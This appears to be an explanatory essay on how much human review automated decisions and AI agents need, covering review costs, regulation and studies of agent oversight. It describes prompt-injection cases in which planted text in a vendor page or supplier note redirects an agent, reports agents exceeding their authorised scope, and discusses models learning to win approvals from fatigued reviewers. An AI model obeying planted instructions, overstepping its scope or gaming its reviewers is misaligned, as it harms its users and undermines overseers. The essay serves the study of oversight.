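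A bank's loan decisions are rated high risk, and a clinic's appointment scheduling is rated low to medium. A school's predictions of which students will struggle are rated medium-high, so a teacher or counsellor should check them before acting on them.

But Kandikatla and Radeljić also want human confirmation, or outright human authority, for "safety-critical maneuvers such as collision avoidance" in autonomous vehicles. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop once it brakes hard. If the driver takes a second and a half to confirm, the car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake, and hits a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at full speed. They warn that review can slow urgent decisions, but their grid does not account for time. The alternative, as in Baum and Laux's example, is to adjust the braking settings beforehand.

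Missile defence is an even clearer exception. Suppose a ship's system is right to fire 98 percent of the time, an operator would catch 60 percent of its errors, and any real missile hits the ship if the system waits for approval. Suppose also that losing the ship is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Requiring approval then prevents 0.012 losses per engagement and causes 0.98, about 80 times as many. Even if only 82 percent of the system's targets were hostile, as with Patriot in Iraq, requiring approval would prevent about 0.11 losses per engagement and cause 0.82.

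When nobody has time to approve what a weapon does in combat, high stakes still call for human control, but people have to exercise it earlier. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires safety features, cybersecurity and operator controls consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous weapon should have better safeguards.

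Organisations can abuse this exception, because they sometimes create the time pressure themselves. Defenders have to stop an incoming missile before it hits, but the rush before the Minab strike reportedly came from the plan for a huge first assault, and the school would still have been there the next day. A commander can check whether the urgency is self-imposed by asking what would happen if the system did nothing for an hour. If an attack would just start later than planned, there is time for a proper review.

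### Small errors repeated many times

An error that does $20 of harm looks unimportant when an official rates the stakes of a single decision. If the software makes 10 million such decisions and gets 2 percent wrong, it does a total of $4 million of harm to 200,000 people.

Those totals justify paying people to examine the system as a whole, but not to approve every decision, which would cost $150 million and prevent $2.4 million of harm. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would cost $45,000. If that revealed a fault behind half of the errors, fixing it would save $2 million over the next 10 million decisions.

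People can also approve a rule before the software uses it to decide any cases. The unlawful Robodebt claims averaged about A$4,000 per person, but they came from one method of averaging income. Testing that method on a few hundred old cases with full pay records would probably have exposed the problem.

Harm can build up faster when a system acts on its own mistakes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer and may spend up to 50,000 rupees on each order. A vendor hides an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and pays 20 percent above the market price on 40 orders before the monthly review. If each order was at the limit, the manufacturer overpaid by about 8,300 rupees per order and 333,000 in total. The limit on single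 orders did not cap the total, but a monthly cap or an alert after several orders from one vendor could have stopped the losses sooner.

They also propose a formula for how many actions to review. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β the extent to which unreviewed errors make one another worse. The average cost per action is

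c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

and when h is less than c, this is lowest at

a = (c − h) / 2βh

or at 1, meaning no review at all, if the formula gives a larger number. With β at 1.5 and h at 30 percent of the review cost, the agent should take 78 percent of its actions without review. If h rises to 80 percent of the review cost, the figure falls to 8 percent. Without the compounding effect, reviewing nothing would be cheapest in both cases, since a review costs more than the harm from an isolated error. When h is greater than c, a person should review everything.

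The formula assumes that review removes all the harm. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of it, c − h becomes c − 0.6h, and the 8 percent rises to 22 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system, so the formula shows why compounding errors justify more review, but a company can't use it to decide how much review to do.

The stakes of a decision may also depend on what other organisations do. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, makes this point in discussing people whom the same algorithm shuts out everywhere. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 8,000 gets three refusals. If all three use the same score, one in 20 does. Each bank might rate a refusal as a moderate harm because the customer can go elsewhere,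 but that is no longer true once the others have bought the same software.

### Who rates the stakes

The cost comparison counts harm to everybody, but an organisation may count only the harm it has to pay for. In the example where L is $5,000, approval prevents $60 of harm per case and costs $15. If the organisation bears a fifth of the harm, such as through complaints or compensation, approval saves it only $12 per case, so it will prefer to skip approval. Approval is in its own interest only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm. Fines and liability can raise the share it bears if victims or regulators can find out who caused the harm.

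Canada leaves the rating to the senior official responsible for the programme that would use the software. The official knows the programme well but has reason to want a low rating, which brings fewer requirements. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not studied how long its mistakes affect people may therefore get a lower score than one that has found lasting harm. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer, because departments would then gain by finding out.

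EU law also gives suppliers a reason to describe their software as preparation for a human decision. A supplier whose product falls within a listed high-risk use may conclude that it is not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The supplier must document its reasoning, and systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. But it is hard for a regulator to tell from the supplier's paperwork how much the human adds to the decision.

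Canada lets outsiders check the rating by requiring departments to publish the final assessment. From Level II upwards, departments must generally also consult independent experts and publish the review or a summary. Level I systems do not need that review, so the experts best placed to dispute the lowest rating are not consulted. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, proposed that the experts review the assessment as well as the system. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems.

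Officials may also rate the stakes too high, because they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful decision that nobody approved than for an unnecessary approval step. When the number of reviewers is fixed, this leaves less time for each case. A reviewer with 480 minutes a day can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 serious cases. If cautious managers classify 400 cases as serious, each gets a little over a minute, and the 40 that needed careful attention will probably not receive it.

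Either kind of mistake is easier to correct if someone revisits the rating after the system has been running for a while. Canada requires departments to do this on a schedule and suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that handle many cases or affect many people. A reviewer who finds 200,000 small errors can raise the rating, even if each one looked trivial when the department filled in the form.

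## Approving, watching and sampling the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service. The stakes can change from one action to the next, so it is hard to give the agent a single rating. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions from agents run by the company's customers, and almost half of those actions were in software engineering.

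### Why approving every action fails

By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests and stop paying close attention over time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The acceptance rate alone does not prove that their attention lapses, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But in a survey of 203 developers, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

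If an agent asks for approval before each of a task's 200 actions, and the user spends half a minute on each request, the approvals take 100 minutes. The user has to stay at the screen throughout, so it might be quicker to do the task by hand. Many people turn the requests off instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking.

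In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the request gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

The user also lacks context. An agent that has read 50 files may ask to delete a database table called "orders_old". The table may be unused, or the agent may have missed a monthly report that relies on it. The user cannot tell which from the request, and finding out would mean repeating much of the agent's work. Agents did exceed their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026.

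### Sorting the actions of one task

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. The shop could sort the agent's 200 actions by how easy they are to undo.

| Action | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the shop's code and error logs | 120 | The agent goes ahead |
| Editing code inside the project and testing it on a copy of the site | 75 | The agent goes ahead; software logs the action and a person checks a sample |
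| Deleting duplicate payment records, refunding customers and publishing the new code | 5 | The agent waits for approval |

An engineer now gets five requests instead of 200, and could spend ten minutes on each and still finish in half the time that 200 hurried approvals would take. The edits are easy to undo because version-control software keeps every earlier copy. The engineer can also read all the edits together before approving publication, which makes more sense than judging 75 fragments.

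Sampling shows whether the sorting works across many tasks. If the shop logs 3,000 edits and tests by its agents each week, someone could check 300 at random for any that went beyond the task.

Whether an agent needs approval for an edit can also depend on where it makes the edit. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such an edit could change the agent's own permissions. Someone who noticed that edit could easily reverse it, but by then the agent might have done things that can't be undone.

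Reading data can also do harm. If an agent reads a password file and the password then reaches someone else, nobody can undo the leak. Singapore's framework for agents therefore covers access to sensitive data as well as reversibility.

It also matters who decides which actions need approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on automated review. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

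The group with rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Approving every action can therefore work better than the alternatives when there are only 18 actions, though Yan's experiment does not show how people would cope with 200. The experiment also suggests that "ask" is a weak rule for something an agent should never do. If the shop's agent has no reason to issue refunds above $500, the shop should block them outright.

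### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sorting by type can fail because the effect of an action may depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

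The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved this recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would be fine if it contained only totals. To see the problem, the user has to connect the request with the original instruction and with a step the agent took several actions ago.

Software can help by recording where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that links each file an agent creates to everything the agent used to make it. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares those origins with the user's instructions and classes the action as allowed, forbidden or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. Its strict setting blocks both forbidden and unknown actions. In tests, the monitor detected 89 percent of 120 violations, and blocking actions cut one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43 to 5 percent.

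They also tested what to show the person who approves. Eighty volunteers, in four groups, each judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
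| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the combined statement over the full log could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

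Even with the best display, volunteers who caught 76 percent of unsafe requests also refused 14 percent of safe ones. If only 10 of 1,000 real requests were unsafe, a user with those rates would stop about eight of them and wrongly refuse about 140 others. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is worthwhile at those rates if an unsafe action does more than about 18 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Deleting the only copy of a customer database is easily that harmful, but a routine edit is not. The user would probably stop fewer than eight, though, because rare errors are harder to catch.

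### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40 percent by the 750th session. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), and experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

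Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is partly convincing, but many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or log what it did. This suggests that they were not simply replacing close review with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages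 may not apply to developers in general.

Anthropic's figures for its customers' agents are more reassuring. Only 0.8 percent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. At 0.8 percent, a task of 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones on average, few enough for a user to examine properly.

But Anthropic was measuring the use of its own models, and Claude did the rating. Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 percent. It rated each action without seeing the whole sequence, so it could also have missed cases like the auditor's file. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

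Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its study measured what users did, not how much harm they prevented. Still, approval experiments independently support its objection to a blanket rule, though they give much less support to leaving irreversible actions unapproved.

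### Twice as many code changes

Developers can also check an agent's finished work before it goes into use. Programmers usually submit a code change for colleagues to review, and the company then accepts ("merges") it or not. If a merged change causes trouble later, someone can undo ("revert") it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-written. Code review also changed a great deal during the study.

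| Share of code changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Software reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The number of code changes that go in without human review has grown faster than their percentage of the total, because the total more than tripled. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99.

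Yet the share of changes that the company accepted fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. This suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, since developers would probably have had to undo more of the extra code if it had been full of obvious faults.

The revert rate does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. People revert a change only when they notice a fault in it, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. A security hole or tangled code that makes future work harder can stay in place for years. The acceptance rate is even less informative, because the company had changed how it decided what to accept. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

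The revert rate may have stayed stable for at least three reasons. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults, the automated reviewers may have caught the ones that people now miss, or the damage may not have appeared yet. To find out which, the company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed.

Data from public projects are mixed on how often people review code written with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those written with AI. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. In a different set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026)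 found that most changes that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, reviewers lack more than time, and a smaller workload may not fix the problem. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to follow what it is doing and know the work well enough to see what is wrong. Someone who mostly watches gets less practice and loses track of the details, and so approves more without thinking.

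They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them. The model could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed explanations that tired people approve, which would make its mistakes even harder to notice.

Some steps of this argument have better support than others. Plenty of evidence, including the research on automation bias, suggests that people monitor reliable machines poorly. Some evidence, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, also suggests that using AI can weaken skills. But much of this evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked an agent's work. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed less brain connectivity. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has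 happened.

The code-review data fit a simpler explanation, that people had a fixed amount of attention and much more code to spread it over. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewing AI's work had steadily eroded people's ability or willingness to criticise it, the number of commented reviews should probably have fallen. Counting commented reviews is only a rough test, because a comment can be trivial.

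The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users doesn't fit a simple decline either. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more engaged from the start than those who gave up. A better test would be to plant errors in the work that the same reviewers check over several months, keeping workload and error frequency constant. A falling catch rate would support Mitchell and colleagues' claim.

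Overloaded reviewers need fewer requests, which sorting provides. Reviewers who are losing their skills also need regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. They also want the person who checks an agent to have nothing to gain from approving its work. This is difficult because that person is usually the user, who wants the task finished.

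They consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem, and reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no screen design can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The experiment with the auditor's file partly supports both sides. Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

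### Combining approval, screening and logs

Developers already combine several forms of oversight, but they use some more than others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53 percent restricted what the agent could reach. Only 20 percent logged or audited its actions.

Automated screening is one option between having a person approve every action and having them approve none. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. A second AI model screens most other actions, first with a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then with a slower check of anything the filter flags. The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row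 or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over, which is a form of referral.

Anthropic tested the screening on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and the screening blocked 0.4 percent of them unnecessarily. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

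Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions go too far. At Anthropic's error rates, the screening would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A false alarm is usually a minor setback, because the agent can try a safer approach. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than turning off all the checks, but may be worse than having a person approve each action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high.

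Similarly, OpenAI's Codex agent can pass approvals to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Two models from the same company may share blind spots, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than that of someone who has checked the facts independently.

Users can also weaken screening by permanently allowing a kind of action they have approved many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. It recommends that approval requests show clearly whether an action can be undone, and that users be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent can continue with the same plan after one action is refused.

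Logs can reveal mistakes that approval and screening missed if independent software records what the agent did, because the agent's own summary may leave them out. The sample should include actions that the screening allowed, since those are where any mistakes it missed will be. Reading logs is repetitive, as the tutors studied by Faas and colleagues found, so a small random sample read carefully is better than a large one skimmed.

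Organisations can then use what reviewers find to set limits in advance. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work when agents act too fast for people to correct them. If the shop's logs show that its agent has been opening customers' bank details to test refunds, the shop can give it invented accounts for testing and remove its access to the real ones, so that nobody has to notice and refuse the next attempt.
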